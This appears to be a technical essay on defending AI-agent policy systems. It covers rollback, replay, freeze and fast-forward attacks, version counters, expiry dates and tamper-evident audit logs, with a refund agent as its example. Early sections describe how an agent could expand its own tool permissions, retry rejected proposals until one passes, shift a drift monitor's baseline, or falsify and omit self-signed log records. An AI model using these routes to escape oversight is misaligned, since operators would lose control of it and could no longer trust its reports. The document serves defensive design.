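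TapPass' *Runtime Tool Discovery & Catalog Promotion* (2026) describes a less direct way to reach a similar result. When an agent tries to use an unknown tool, TapPass refuses the call but adds an entry to a review queue. An operator sees the tool's name, sample arguments and the number of attempts, and can approve the tool for the whole organisation. The agent has in effect made a request, even though its library has no function for one. Later calls to the tool must still pass the checks on their arguments.

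TapPass would also let operators automatically approve any tool that a registered tool server offers. If an agent can change what such a server offers, perhaps because it maintains the server's code, it can add to its own permitted tools without anyone approving the additions. To prevent upward control, operators should leave this option off for any server that agents can modify.

When a person makes the decision, the protection depends on how carefully that person reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked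 89% of the same commands.

These figures may exaggerate how careless people are at work, because Anthropic published them to support making that check the default and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that operators would examine policy changes more carefully if they received only a few.

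An agent that keeps trying after a rejection makes the reviewer's task harder. OpenShell returns the reason for a rejection so that the agent can try again with a narrower rule. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful proposals and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten harmful proposals gets through is about 65%. A real reviewer would probably grow suspicious before the tenth, but limiting repeated proposals would be a simple precaution.

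The consequences also depend on what the reviewer approves. In Codex, a model can replace the human who approves individual actions. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same, so a mistaken approval lets one action through. Approving one $700 refund is likewise a single exception, whereas a new $700 limit applies to every later refund. If software also decides on policy changes, the agent may be able to manipulate it through the text of a request and thereby regain influence over its own policy.

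An operator can also loosen supervision without changing the policy. In TapPass' *Behavior drift monitor*, an operator who receives a drift alert can accept the new behaviour as normal, which restarts the comparison with the baseline. Suppose the agent's average refund rises from $60 to $450, and the operator accepts the increase because they attribute it to a faulty product. The $500 ceiling stays in place, but further refunds of $450 no longer trigger an alert. The agent's behaviour has helped change what counts as suspicious, and a rule about policy alone doesn't prevent that.

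### Making reports tamper-evident

An agent that falsifies its reports doesn't change its policy, but the false reports may persuade an operator to change it, or may hide a theft. The best defence is to have other software write the record. TapPass's gateway logs the calls that pass through it, so a compromised agent can't remove a call from that log. The agent can still put false information in a call, such as a made-up reason for a refund.

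Records created on the host need protection on their way to the authority. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for these records. It is an Internet-Draft by a single author, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The first version appeared in April 2026 and the second in August.

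Each AEBA record describes one action, such as a tool call. It includes a sequence number that rises with every record from that agent, and a hash of the previous record. The first record has 64 zeros in place of that hash. According to the April version Sharif published, the signature covers the time, the sequence number, the identifiers of the agent and the host, and a hash of the whole record.

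Suppose record 41 shows a $480 refund to an accomplice. If somebody on the network changes the amount to $48, the signature no longer verifies. If they delete the record, the collector (the server that gathers the records) receives number 42 straight after number 40, and the hash in record 42 doesn't match record 40. If they resend a copy of the record from another host, the collector can detect the copy because the signed text names the original host.

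Deleting record 41 and everything after it is harder to detect because records 1 to 40 still form a valid chain. The collector receives nothing more whether the agent has stopped working or somebody is blocking its reports. A company can have each host send a signed record at regular intervals, even when the agent is idle, and treat a missing one as an alarm.

The chain also protects records that the collector already has. An attacker who takes over a host at 10:00 and steals its signing key can sign false records from then on, but can't rewrite the records from 9:00 without contradicting the collector's copies. Records still waiting on the host are not protected in this way.

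A valid chain doesn't show that the records are true or complete. The draft lets the host sign records or forward records that the agent has signed. *AEBA*, an article on the DEV Community site, describes the agent process observing and signing its own behaviour, with a separate sensor on the host for agents that can't include the necessary library. A compromised agent that signs its own records can report a $480 refund as $48. It can also omit the refund and number the remaining records consecutively, so that no gap appears.

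Having a separate host service do the signing prevents this when only the agent is compromised, but an attacker who controls the whole host can make the service sign the same false statements. Sharif lists suppression of records on the host among the threats the chain addresses, but the chain can reveal a record's removal only if the record was already signed.

To detect actions that a compromised host never recorded, the company needs evidence from outside the host. The payment provider, for example, keeps its own list of refunds. If that list has 52 refunds and the agent's records have 45, something is wrong, even if every signature and hash is valid. For actions that stay on the host, such as reading a customer file, there may be no outside record to compare.

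## Version numbers that only rise

An attacker who can't sign policies can still misuse version 15, because its signature is still valid. They could take over a relay that passes policies to the hosts, or the server where the authority keeps its old policies, and send version 15 to a host that is enforcing version 17. The signature verifies and the identifier matches, so a host that checked nothing else would go back to allowing $5,000 refunds.

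Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, found this weakness in package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Three of the ten they examined (APT, APT-RPM and YaST) verified a signature on the central file that describes a whole release, but didn't compare the file's timestamp with that of the last one they had accepted. An attacker could therefore serve an old, correctly signed release with known security holes. Most package managers wouldn't replace an installed program with an older one, so the attack worked when a user installed something new. A fourth package manager, Stork, compared timestamps and refused older files.

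The researchers easily got into a position to serve old files. They invented a company and an administrator, rented a server for $200 a month and offered it as an official download mirror to five Linux distributions. All five accepted, and military and government computers were among those that connected to the server. Agent hosts usually get their policies from a single authority over an encrypted connection, which gives an attacker fewer openings, but relays, caches and backups can hold old signed policies.

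### The rule and what it guarantees

To fix this, each host stores the number of the policy it last applied. It accepts an incoming policy only if that policy's number is higher, and then replaces the stored number with the new one. A host that has applied version 17 will therefore reject version 17 and all earlier versions, whoever sends them.

The rule doesn't depend on a clock. TapPass's hosts also reject messages more than five minutes old, which would stop most recordings of version 15. But a message recorded four minutes ago passes that check, and a much older one may pass too if the host's clock is wrong.

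The signature has to cover the version number, or an attacker could put a new number on an old policy. Radicle's *Disclosure of Replay Attack Vulnerability in Signed References* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a peer-to-peer system for sharing code. Each Radicle user signs a list of their branches and the commit that each branch points to. Other computers accept only additions to a user's history of lists, which is meant to prevent anyone from restoring an old list. But the signature covered only the list, not its place in the history, so an attacker could copy an old list with its signature and add it as the newest entry. A repository might then appear empty or lose a security fix.

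Radicle released a fix 32 days after a user reported the flaw. Each signed list now includes the hash of the entry before it, so an old list is no longer valid at the end of the history. Radicle also searched two well-connected computers for signs of attacks and found repeated lists in 199 of about 7,100 repositories. These repeats don't show that anyone exploited the flaw, because a user who makes a change, undoes it and makes it again also signs the same list twice.

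Policies could use hashes in the same way, but version numbers are more convenient because a host that has been offline can go straight from version 14 to version 17. With hashes, it would need the entries in between to check the chain.

The rule compares a new policy with the last one this host applied, even if the authority has since issued newer ones. If a host was offline while the authority issued versions 16 and 17, it still has version 15, and an attacker can get it to accept a recorded copy of version 16. The Update Framework (TUF) reduces this risk. Its clients first fetch a short signed list of current version numbers. Once a client has accepted a list that includes version 17 of a file, it refuses later lists that name version 16, even if it never downloaded version 17.

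A newly enrolled host has no number to compare with, so it would accept any version. The authority can prevent this by sending the current version number at enrolment, along with the pinned key.

If a TapPass host applies version 17 but its acknowledgement gets lost, the authority sends version 17 again and the host rejects it because the number is not higher. The host should reply with the version number it already has, or the authority will keep resending. TUF treats an equal number on its most frequently updated file as normal, so the client discards the new copy without reporting an error.

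### Rollback, replay, mixing and fast-forward

Replay is a method of attack that can cause a rollback. Resending version 17 to a host that already has it is a replay that changes nothing, and restoring an old disk can cause a rollback without anyone resending a message. Sources use these terms differently. When an old release reaches a client, Cappos and colleagues call it a replay attack, but TUF calls it a rollback attack.

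| Attack | In the refund example | Does the version rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | An attacker resends a recorded message | Yes, if the host has already applied that version or a later one |
| Rollback | A host with version 17 returns to version 15 | Yes, if the old policy arrives as a message and the host still has its number |
| Mixing | A host combines parts of versions 15 and 17 | Not if each part has its own number |
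| Fast-forward | A key thief signs a policy with an enormous number, and hosts then refuse version 18 | No, the rule makes this attack possible |

The version rule also does nothing against a freeze, since the host receives no new policy to check.

Mixing could happen if the authority sent refund limits and approval rules as two signed files, each with its own version number. In version 15, the limits file allows refunds up to $5,000 and the approvals file requires a manager's consent above $500. Version 17 lowers the limit to $500 and drops the consent requirement, because no refund can exceed $500. An attacker delivers the new approvals file but holds back the new limits file. Neither file's version number has gone down, but the host now pays refunds of up to $5,000 without anyone's consent, a policy the company never had.

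TUF's snapshot file prevents this, because clients refuse any combination of versions that it doesn't list. Portage, another package manager that Cappos and colleagues examined, signed each package's description separately, so an attacker could combine packages from different dates. With APT, an attacker had to serve everything as it stood on a single date. TapPass avoids mixing in transit by compiling all of an installation's rules into one signed file.

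A fast-forward attack requires the signing key. If a thief gives a forged policy the largest number the version field can hold, no genuine policy can replace it. Changing the key alone doesn't help, because the hosts still store the number. If the thief chose a smaller number, the company can learn it from the hosts' reports and issue its next policy with a higher one.

TUF can recover even from the largest version number. When a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, including the version numbers in them. Deleting those numbers would normally let clients accept old files again, but here the old files were signed with a replaced key, which clients now reject. A policy system could do the same by numbering its signing keys and comparing key numbers before policy version numbers. The first policy signed with key 2 would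 then outrank every policy signed with key 1.

### What Open Policy Agent and Chrome check

Signed policies are common in existing products, but some products don't check whether a policy is newer than the one it replaces. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that other software consults to decide whether to allow a request. It can download policies in signed bundles. According to OPA's *Bundles*, OPA verifies the signature, checks that the bundle contains exactly the files listed in it, and compares each file's hash. An old bundle passes all these checks. The signer can include the time of signing, but OPA ignores it during verification. A bundle can also carry a revision label, but the label is free text, such as a Git commit hash, and has no defined order.

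Somebody who controls the bundle server could therefore put last month's signed bundle back, and OPA would activate it. In the documentation's example, OPA checks for updates every 10 to 20 seconds, so all hosts would probably have the old policy within half a minute. Some operators may like this because they can undo a bad policy the same way. A company that wants hosts to reject older bundles has to add the check itself, and OPA accepts custom verification code.

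Companies use Chrome's cloud policies to manage browsers and ChromeOS devices. At least in 2017, the code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gave each policy a timestamp instead of a version number and rejected a policy whose timestamp was too early. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft, requires a rising sequence number for firmware updates and allows a timestamp to serve as one, because timestamps keep the numbers synchronized everywhere without extra administration.

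With timestamps, a faulty clock at the authority can cause a fast-forward by accident. If the clock runs a year ahead for one afternoon, every host that receives a policy that afternoon will refuse correctly dated policies for the next year. Until April 2017, Chrome guarded against this by refusing policies dated in the future. A Chromium developer, emaxx, removed that check in *Remove the "not_after" validation of policy timestamps*. In the change description, emaxx acknowledged the danger of a server error but judged that the check did more harm than good, because devices' own clocks are often wrong. A counter avoids this trade-off as long as the authority never loses count.

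### Where the host keeps the number

If the host service keeps the number only in memory, it loses the number whenever it restarts, and version 15 becomes acceptable again. TUF therefore requires clients to write each accepted file to permanent storage and compare new files with it. According to the 2022 security advisory reproduced in Vulners' *OSV:CVE 2022 29173*, for every file except the root file, the go-tuf implementation ignored the stored copy and compared the new version number with zero, so the check always passed.

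TapPass doesn't specify where its hosts keep the number. If it were in a separate file from the policy, a crash between the two writes would leave the files mismatched. A host updating from version 15 to version 17 that crashed after writing only the number would still enforce version 15, but would reject version 17 as a duplicate. If it crashed after writing only the policy, it would enforce version 17, but its stored number would still be 15, so an attacker could roll it back to version 16. Keeping the number inside the policy file avoids both problems, because TapPass replaces that file in one indivisible step.

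Restoring a disk defeats all of these arrangements. Suppose an administrator repairs a broken virtual machine by restoring last week's snapshot. The snapshot contains both policy version 15 and the remembered number 15, so the two match and the host starts with a $5,000 ceiling, even though nobody has sent it a policy. The same can happen when companies create new hosts from saved images, which may be months old. Chrome's code for extension policies had the same limitation, because it took the time of the last accepted policy from the stored policy itself. ChromeOS also skips the timestamp check when it loads a stored policy. Mattias Nissler, who made that change for user policies, explained that devices with unreliable clocks would otherwise ignore their policy.

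To detect a restored disk, the host needs a number stored somewhere else.

| Where the number is | After a restart | After someone restores the disk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's memory | Lost | Lost | Every restart reopens the way to old policies |
| Host's disk | Kept | Goes back with the policy | Backups, snapshots and old images |
| Counter in a security chip | Kept | Kept | A virtual machine's chip may be software that the snapshot includes |
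| Authority's records | Kept | Kept | The host must reach the authority to learn the number |

Many computers have a security chip with a counter that software can raise but not lower. At startup, the host service compares this counter with the version of the policy on disk, which requires no network connection. If the counter is at 17 and the disk has version 15, the service keeps the agent stopped until version 17 or later arrives. To survive a crash, the service should write a new policy to disk before it raises the counter. If a crash comes between the two steps, the service finds version 17 on disk and the counter at 15, and can safely raise the counter.

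The authority's records are easier to use because TapPass's authority already stores the last version each host acknowledged. When the restored host reconnects and reports version 15, the authority can compare that with its record of version 17 and send the current policy. Until then the host enforces the old ceiling. The agent's short-lived tokens limit the damage, since those in last week's snapshot have expired. The authority should issue new tokens only after the host has acknowledged the current policy.

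The authority can also lose track of the latest version number. If the company restores the authority's database from a backup made before version 16, the authority will number its next policy 16 again. Hosts with version 17 will refuse both that policy and the next version 17. Hosts that were offline when the original versions were sent may accept the new ones, so two hosts could report the same version number and enforce different rules. After restoring the database, the company should check the hosts for the highest version any of them has applied and continue from a number above it. It should compare policy hashes as well as version numbers.

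### A fixed minimum and a lockfile

Microsoft's ADR 0029, the proposal for signed bundles, relies instead on a minimum version the operator sets for each publisher in the trust file. The loader accepts any bundle at or above that version, and the minimum doesn't rise when a host installs something newer. Suppose the operator set the minimum to 1.12.0, and hosts now run 1.17.0 of the refund rules. The loader still accepts versions 1.12.0 to 1.16.0, including 1.15.0 with its $5,000 ceiling, unless they are more than 365 days old or the publisher or operator has revoked them.

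The lockfile closes most of this gap, because hosts load only the exact bundles recorded in it.

| Version offered to a host that runs 1.17.0 | Number that only rises | Minimum of 1.12.0 alone | Minimum and a lockfile for 1.17.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11.0 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 1.15.0 | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| 1.17.0 | Refused as a duplicate | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1.18.0 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused until the operator installs it |

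This protection fails if an attacker can replace the lockfile with last month's copy and put the old bundle back, because version 1.15.0 then gets loaded. ADR 0029 recommends running a regular check on production machines to catch edited policy files, but that check compares the files with the lockfile, so it would pass if both were old. Microsoft also suggests that the company's build system sign a statement containing the lockfile's hash, which hosts could verify at startup. This would expose a hand-edited lockfile, but not a complete old release in which the lockfile and the statement match.

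That last case can happen without an attacker. The lockfile ships with the application, so a developer who rolls the application back to last month's release to fix an unrelated fault also restores last month's refund ceiling. The operator can prevent this by raising the minimum to 1.17.0, as long as the trust file reaches the hosts separately from the application. If both ship in the same package, the rollback also restores the old minimum.

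A single minimum for each publisher is also too coarse. In ADR 0029's example, the minimum for the corporate publisher is 1.2.0, but the sample lockfile includes a spending-limit bundle from the same publisher at version 0.4.1. The loader applies the same checks to every bundle, so it would refuse that one. An operator could lower the minimum to 0.4.1, but this would also admit every version of the publisher's health-privacy policy from 0.4.1 upward. A separate minimum for each bundle would solve the problem.

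In exchange, a fixed minimum lets the operator go back to an earlier version. If a publisher's version 1.17.0 is faulty, the operator can reinstall 1.16.0 without waiting for the publisher. This matters more in ADR 0029 than in TapPass, where a single authority can issue a corrected policy.

### Checking and writing in one step

A host can check version numbers correctly and still end up with an older policy if something changes between the check and the write. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure of this kind in October 2025, which involved no attacker. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates its name into the addresses of working servers.

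AWS updated those DNS records automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan of which servers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently so that the others could continue if one failed. Each copy took the latest plan and applied it to a list of endpoints, the names through which customers reach the service. Before starting, it checked once that its plan was newer than the one already applied.

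On the night of 19 October the following happened.

1. One Enactor passed the check but then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly to every endpoint, and started a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. The first Enactor reached the main endpoint for the region and replaced the newer plan with its own old one. Its check was by then out of date.
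5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses for the main endpoint disappeared.

The deletion left the system inconsistent, and no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Customers had trouble connecting to DynamoDB in the region for almost three hours, and problems in other services lasted until the next afternoon. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

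Each Enactor made its changes in transactions, so no endpoint could end up with a mix of two plans. But the plans were compared outside the transaction. TapPass's atomic file replacement has the same limit, since it guarantees that the host has a complete policy but not that the policy is the newest one to arrive.

TapPass's design could have a similar fault, because a host both fetches policies and receives them from the authority. Suppose a host has version 14. One part of the host service fetches version 15, confirms that 15 is higher than 14, and then waits for a slow disk. Meanwhile, the authority issues versions 16 and 17. Another part of the service receives version 17, confirms that 17 is higher than 14, and writes it. The first part then resumes and writes version 15. Both checks were correct when they were made, but the host has gone back to the $5,000 ceiling.

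To prevent this, the service can use a lock that only one part of the service can hold at a time. While holding the lock, that part reads the current version number, compares it with the new one and writes the policy. A database can do the same with a single instruction that writes version 15 only if the current version is still 14.

The host service also has to pass each policy on to several enforcement points, much as the Enactor worked through its endpoints. It could hold the lock until the last one has the new policy, but restarting a container may take a while, and an urgent change would have to wait. Alternatively, each enforcement point could store its own version number and make its own comparison. Before the service deletes an old policy file, it should also confirm that no enforcement point is using it, however old the file is.

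### Undoing a bad policy

If an operator mistakenly publishes version 18 with a ceiling of $50,000, the authority has to correct it by signing the rules from version 17 as version 19. Hosts that applied version 18 would refuse version 17 if the authority sent it again, but hosts will accept version 19 whether or not they applied version 18. Radicle users go back in a similar way, by adding a new entry with the old contents to a history that only grows.

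Copying all of version 17 may undo useful changes along with the mistake. If version 18 also blocked a network address that attackers were using, the copy would unblock it. The operator should instead correct the refund rule and have the authority compile the policy again. Logging both the version number and the hash of the rules also helps. If versions 17 and 19 contain the same rules, their hashes will match, but the version numbers will still distinguish refunds the agent made before the mistake from those it made after the correction.

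The company also cannot undo a policy change without its authority. If the authority or its signing key is unavailable, nobody can return the hosts to version 17 through the normal channel, so the agents must either continue under the $50,000 ceiling or stop.

A different approach is to compare how strict two policies are. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) presents an open-source system for governing agents that receives signed recommendations for changing how it scores risk. The system checks the signature and expiry date, rejects changes that loosen the rules, and by default asks an operator to approve the rest. Quadri describes this as extending TUF's rollback protection from version numbers to policy strength. A host that refused every loosening would reject version 15 because its $5,000 ceiling is higher than $500, regardless of the version number. But if an operator lowered the ceiling to $5 by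 mistake, the same host would refuse to go back to $500.

KYA lets a customer tighten the platform's default settings but never loosen them below the default. If KYA compares settings only with the defaults, a customer can relax a setting that turned out too strict. But an old setting that was looser than the present one and still stricter than the default would also pass the check, so only the expiry date or the operator could stop it.

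## Expiry dates and the problem of withheld updates

Under the version rule, a host compares each policy it receives with the one it already has, so it has nothing to compare if version 17 never arrives. A host on version 15 that receives nothing for a day can't tell whether the company left its rules unchanged or somebody is discarding the company's messages, and in either case it keeps allowing refunds of up to $5,000.

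In a *freeze attack*, an attacker tries to keep a host from noticing that the authority has issued a newer policy, so that the host stays on the genuine one it already has. The attacker can drop the new message, or answer every request for updates with a copy of the previous answer. Cappos and colleagues distinguish this from replay, in which a client receives something older than what it has already seen. All ten package managers they examined were vulnerable to freeze attacks, even Stork, which refused older files.

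In the paper that introduced The Update Framework (TUF), Samuel and colleagues concluded that an update system has to verify that updates are recent as well as authenticate their content. None of the systems they reviewed used signed files to show that its information was recent. Most either relied on an encrypted connection to the server or had no protection.

An expiry date lets a host detect that policy updates have stopped arriving. The authority signs the date along with the policy and sends a renewal before that date passes. If the renewals stop, the policy expires and the host knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is an attacker or a network fault. Under The Update Framework's specification, a client counts as protected if it notices that it can't update, and the application decides how to respond. An ordinary computer can stop installing new software while its existing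 programs keep running, but an agent host has to decide whether the agent itself may continue. The expiry date limits the use of an old policy only if the agent stops.

### How long a cut-off host can act on an old policy

Suppose the host itself checks refunds, each renewal lasts 300 seconds, the host's clock may be up to 30 seconds slow, and a refund takes at most 60 seconds.

1. At 10:00:00 the authority signs a renewal of version 15, valid until 10:05:00.
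2. A moment later an operator publishes version 17. An attacker blocks it and everything after it.
3. The host's slow clock shows 10:05:00 when the time is really 10:05:30. Until then, the agent can start refunds under version 15.
4. A refund that starts at the last moment finishes at 10:06:30.

The longest time is therefore the sum of the message lifetime, the clock error and the duration of the longest action already under way, or 300 + 30 + 60 = 390 seconds. Slow delivery doesn't lengthen this time, because the authority fixes the expiry date when it signs the message. The authority must also stop renewing version 15 as soon as it issues version 17.

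*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) makes a similar calculation for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. Each copy comes with a lease, a right to use it for a limited time. The usable time is the lease's full term minus the delivery time and an allowance for clock error. If an agent host subtracts the 30-second allowance in the same way, it stops earlier, and the limit falls to 360 seconds. With a delivery time of two seconds, it can use each renewal for 268 seconds.

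Once a lease had expired, the server could also change the file without waiting for an answer from a computer it couldn't reach. Likewise, at 10:06:30 the company can assume that no working host still applies the $5,000 ceiling, even if some hosts never acknowledged version 17. It can't assume this about a compromised host, which may ignore the expiry date.

The 60 seconds for an action under way is the least certain of the three figures. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have created another token or started a long-running job, and that neither necessarily stops when the first token expires, so it treats both as open until there is evidence that they have ended. If the refund agent schedules a batch of payments for midnight, the real limit is hours. The company can prevent this by checking the policy again immediately before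 each payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes MasuGate, a system that similarly requires the policy in force just before an action takes effect to account for that action.

A time limit also allows more harm the faster an agent works. An agent making 60 tool calls a minute could issue $1.65 million in $5,000 refunds in the 330 seconds before the host stops it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes limiting the number of operations instead. If each renewal covers up to 50 refunds, the agent can pay out at most $250,000 per renewal, however fast it works. The company still needs the time limit, since a slow agent could otherwise spread its 50 refunds over weeks.

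### Renewing a policy that hasn't changed

TapPass's messages expire after five minutes, and the host service rejects any message whose version number isn't higher than the one it has applied. These two rules conflict when a company doesn't change its policy. Keeping the policy fresh for a day takes at least 288 renewals. If each renewal gets a new number, version 17 becomes version 305 by the next day even though the policy hasn't changed. If the number stays at 17, the host rejects every renewal as a duplicate. TapPass doesn't specify which should happen.

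Raising the version number each time would be wasteful because each update makes the agent's library reconnect its clients. New file restrictions also require a container restart, so a host service that didn't notice the rules were unchanged could restart the agent 288 times a day. Operators would also no longer be able to tell from the version number when a rule had changed.

A second gap is that nothing in TapPass's design removes an applied policy when its expiry date passes. The host service checks the date when a message arrives, which prevents late delivery but not a freeze. Only the expiry of the agent's access tokens would stop the agent.

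Three changes could resolve the conflict.

| Remedy | What the authority sends at each renewal | Key that signs it | Clock that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate freshness statement | A short file naming the current policy | A key that can't sign policies | The host's |
| Equal number with identical hash | Version 17 with a later expiry date | The policy key | The host's |
| Short-lived tokens | New tokens | The token issuer's key | The gateway's and the tool broker's |

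TUF's timestamp role signs a freshness statement, a small file that has its own version number and expiry date and identifies the current list of files by version and hash. The statement's version number rises with every renewal, even while the policy stays at version 17. When the authority issues version 18 of the policy, the next statement leads to a list that includes it. A host that receives the list but not the policy can then detect that version 18 is missing.

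Someone who steals the timestamp key can keep declaring an old policy current. According to Samuel and colleagues, that freeze can last until one of the files signed with other keys expires. The policy should therefore have its own expiry date, perhaps a week away, in addition to the five-minute statement.

Programmers can get the checks on the statement wrong. In TUF's specification, the client compares version numbers before it checks the new file's expiry date, and stops without an error if the numbers are equal. A host that followed this literally would raise no alarm if an attacker kept repeating the last statement, so the host service also needs a timer on the statement it already has. OSV's vulnerability notice *tough timestamp metadata is cached when it fails snapshot rollback check* (2025) describes another mistake, in which the TUF client tough stored a new timestamp file that had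 failed a rollback check.

Accepting an equal number would require a smaller change to TapPass. Envoy's *xDS REST and gRPC protocol* describes a working example. Envoy, a program that directs network traffic, normally keeps its last configuration if it loses contact with the management server. Operators can give parts of the configuration a limited lifetime, which the server extends by sending a "heartbeat" with the same version number and no content. Envoy then changes only the lifetime.

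A policy host could accept a second message numbered 17 if its rules have the same hash as the rules already in force. The hash must leave out the dates, which differ in every renewal. A different hash under the same number should raise an alarm, because it means the authority has signed two different policies as version 17. The host should also ignore any renewal that expires earlier than its current policy, or an attacker could shorten the policy's life by resending an old renewal. But the key that signs policies also has to sign every renewal, so the company can't keep it offline.

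With short-lived tokens, the policy needs no expiry date, because the agent loses its access when its token expires. TapPass already plans to use such tokens, and the gateway and tool broker can check them without relying on the host's clock. But an attacker who controls a relay might pass on new tokens and drop new policies, leaving the agent working under version 15. The authority can prevent this by renewing tokens only after the host has acknowledged the current version, the same precaution as for a restored disk. Token expiry also stops only the actions that need a token. The agent can no longer call its model, but a script it has already started on the host may keep running.

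The freshness statement is the best choice for a company that keeps its policy keys offline. TapPass needs its policy key online anyway to deliver changes in seconds, so accepting equal numbers would be simpler. It should also keep the tokens, because they still work when a host's clock is wrong.

### What short lifetimes cost

A host should renew well before its policy expires, so it has time to retry if a message gets lost. If 10,000 hosts renew every 150 seconds, the authority has to send about 67 signed messages a second, or 5.76 million a day. This takes little computation, since one processor core can make thousands of Ed25519 signatures a second. The bigger drawback is that every agent now depends on the authority being available. The table assumes that hosts renew halfway through each lifetime, at evenly spread times, and stop their agents at expiry.

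| Lifetime | Signed messages a second | First agents stop after an outage of | All agents stopped after | Longest use of an old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5.6 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 1.5 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.23 | 12 hours | 1 day | 1 day 1.5 minutes |

The times given for agents to stop do not include clock errors. With a five-minute lifetime, every agent in the company could easily stop before someone restarts a failed server by hand.

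Software updates can use much longer lifetimes. The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends about one day for the timestamp file, and Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* uses ten days in its example. Samuel and colleagues note that the lifetime can't be shorter than a day or two if the servers that copy the files synchronise only once a day. A relay that stores policies for agent hosts would impose a similar minimum.

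Even a signed file that is valid for days will expire if its automatic renewal stops. On 29 January 2025, Attila-SWE (2025) reported being unable to update Joomla, a program for running websites, because its TUF timestamp had expired at about 1 a.m. that day. Joomla's developers fixed the problem the same day. In June 2026 another user reported the same error with a newly expired timestamp, and said three days later that it had gone. The error blocked an update but didn't shut down the websites, whereas the same lapse in a policy system that stops agents at expiry would have stopped all of them.

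The authority can sign less often by renewing many hosts with one message. Gray and Cheriton proposed this for system files that many computers read and few people change. The server would regularly broadcast one extension covering all these files, leaving out any file that somebody wanted to change. TUF also uses one timestamp file for all clients. With this approach, the authority would sign one message every 150 seconds instead of 10,000.

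But TapPass gives each agent installation its own policy, so the list behind that statement would need 10,000 entries. Samuel and colleagues ran into this problem in a trial with PyPI, a public collection of more than 8,000 Python libraries. Their list was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and it changed whenever a developer released anything. If 10,000 hosts each downloaded a compressed list of that size, the authority would send 4.6 gigabytes after every policy change. A hash tree would avoid this, because it lets a host check its own entry against one signed hash using about 14 other hashes.

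### What an attacker gains from the host's clock

An expiry date protects a host only if the host's clock is accurate. If an attacker blocks version 17 and holds the clock at 10:04, the renewal that expires at 10:05 stays valid indefinitely. If the attacker instead sets the clock a day ahead, every genuine message looks expired and the agent stops.

Somebody with administrator rights on the host can switch off the expiry check instead of changing the clock, and TapPass's agent, which lacks those rights, shouldn't be able to change the clock. The more likely attackers are people who can interfere with time messages on the network and those who control the machine that a virtual host runs on. Davis, in *Time as an Attack Surface*, notes that virtual machines often take their time from the machine they run on, and that many networks don't authenticate time messages. Small, steady changes are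 harder to detect than a sudden jump. A clock that runs 1% slow loses three seconds in five minutes but more than 14 minutes in a day, after which the host could accept a message that expired 14 minutes earlier.

The deployment advice for Uptane, a standard for software updates in cars, recommends getting the time through Network Time Security, an extension that authenticates the time messages computers already use. It also permits Roughtime, a newer protocol for obtaining signed, approximate time. It advises against trusting GPS time, because attackers often forge civilian GPS signals. The small computers in the car also refuse any time earlier than the last one they accepted that was signed with the same key. An agent host could add a similar check by never letting its clock fall behind the issue time of the latest signed policy message.

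Refusing earlier times doesn't stop an attacker from holding the clock still. The host service can guard against that by measuring the 300 seconds with a monotonic clock, a counter of elapsed time that ignores changes to the date. But the counter typically restarts after a reboot, and on some systems it pauses while the machine sleeps. Even with authenticated time, an attacker who steals the time server's key can make old messages look current or current ones look expired.

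A fresh random challenge lets the host check freshness without knowing the date.

1. The host service generates a long random number, sends it to the authority and starts its counter.
2. The authority signs a reply containing that number, the host's identifier, and the current policy's version and hash.
3. The host service checks the signature and that the number matches. It then treats the named policy as current until its counter reaches 300 seconds.

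The authority can't have signed the reply before it received the number, so a recording of an earlier reply fails the check. Because the host counts from the request, an attacker gains nothing by delaying the reply. If it takes four minutes to arrive, the host can rely on it for only one more minute. An ordinary counter gains or loses far less than a second in five minutes, so the 30-second allowance for clock error almost disappears and the limit falls from 390 seconds to about 360.

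Samuel and colleagues describe Google's Client Update Protocol, which has a similar purpose. It uses one request and one response over an insecure connection to establish that an update message is fresh.

The authority has to sign these replies on demand, so it can't leave them on a relay in advance. If each host gets its own reply, the load is again about 67 signatures a second. One version of Uptane reduces the load by having the car's main computer collect random numbers from its smaller computers and send them together to a time server, which signs the time along with the numbers. A relay could do the same for a few hundred agent hosts.

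The numbers also have to be unpredictable. If an attacker could guess a host's next number, they could request a reply while version 15 was still current and send it to the host after version 17 came out. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot can create this risk because it can return the random number generator to an earlier state, so the host service should add new randomness before it sends its first challenge.

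## Bringing hosts up to date after an outage

After an outage, an agent shouldn't resume until its host has the current policy. To find out which hosts missed a change, the authority compares the desired version, the one a host should enforce, with the *acknowledged version*, the last one the host reported. The applied version, the one the host is enforcing, may differ from both.

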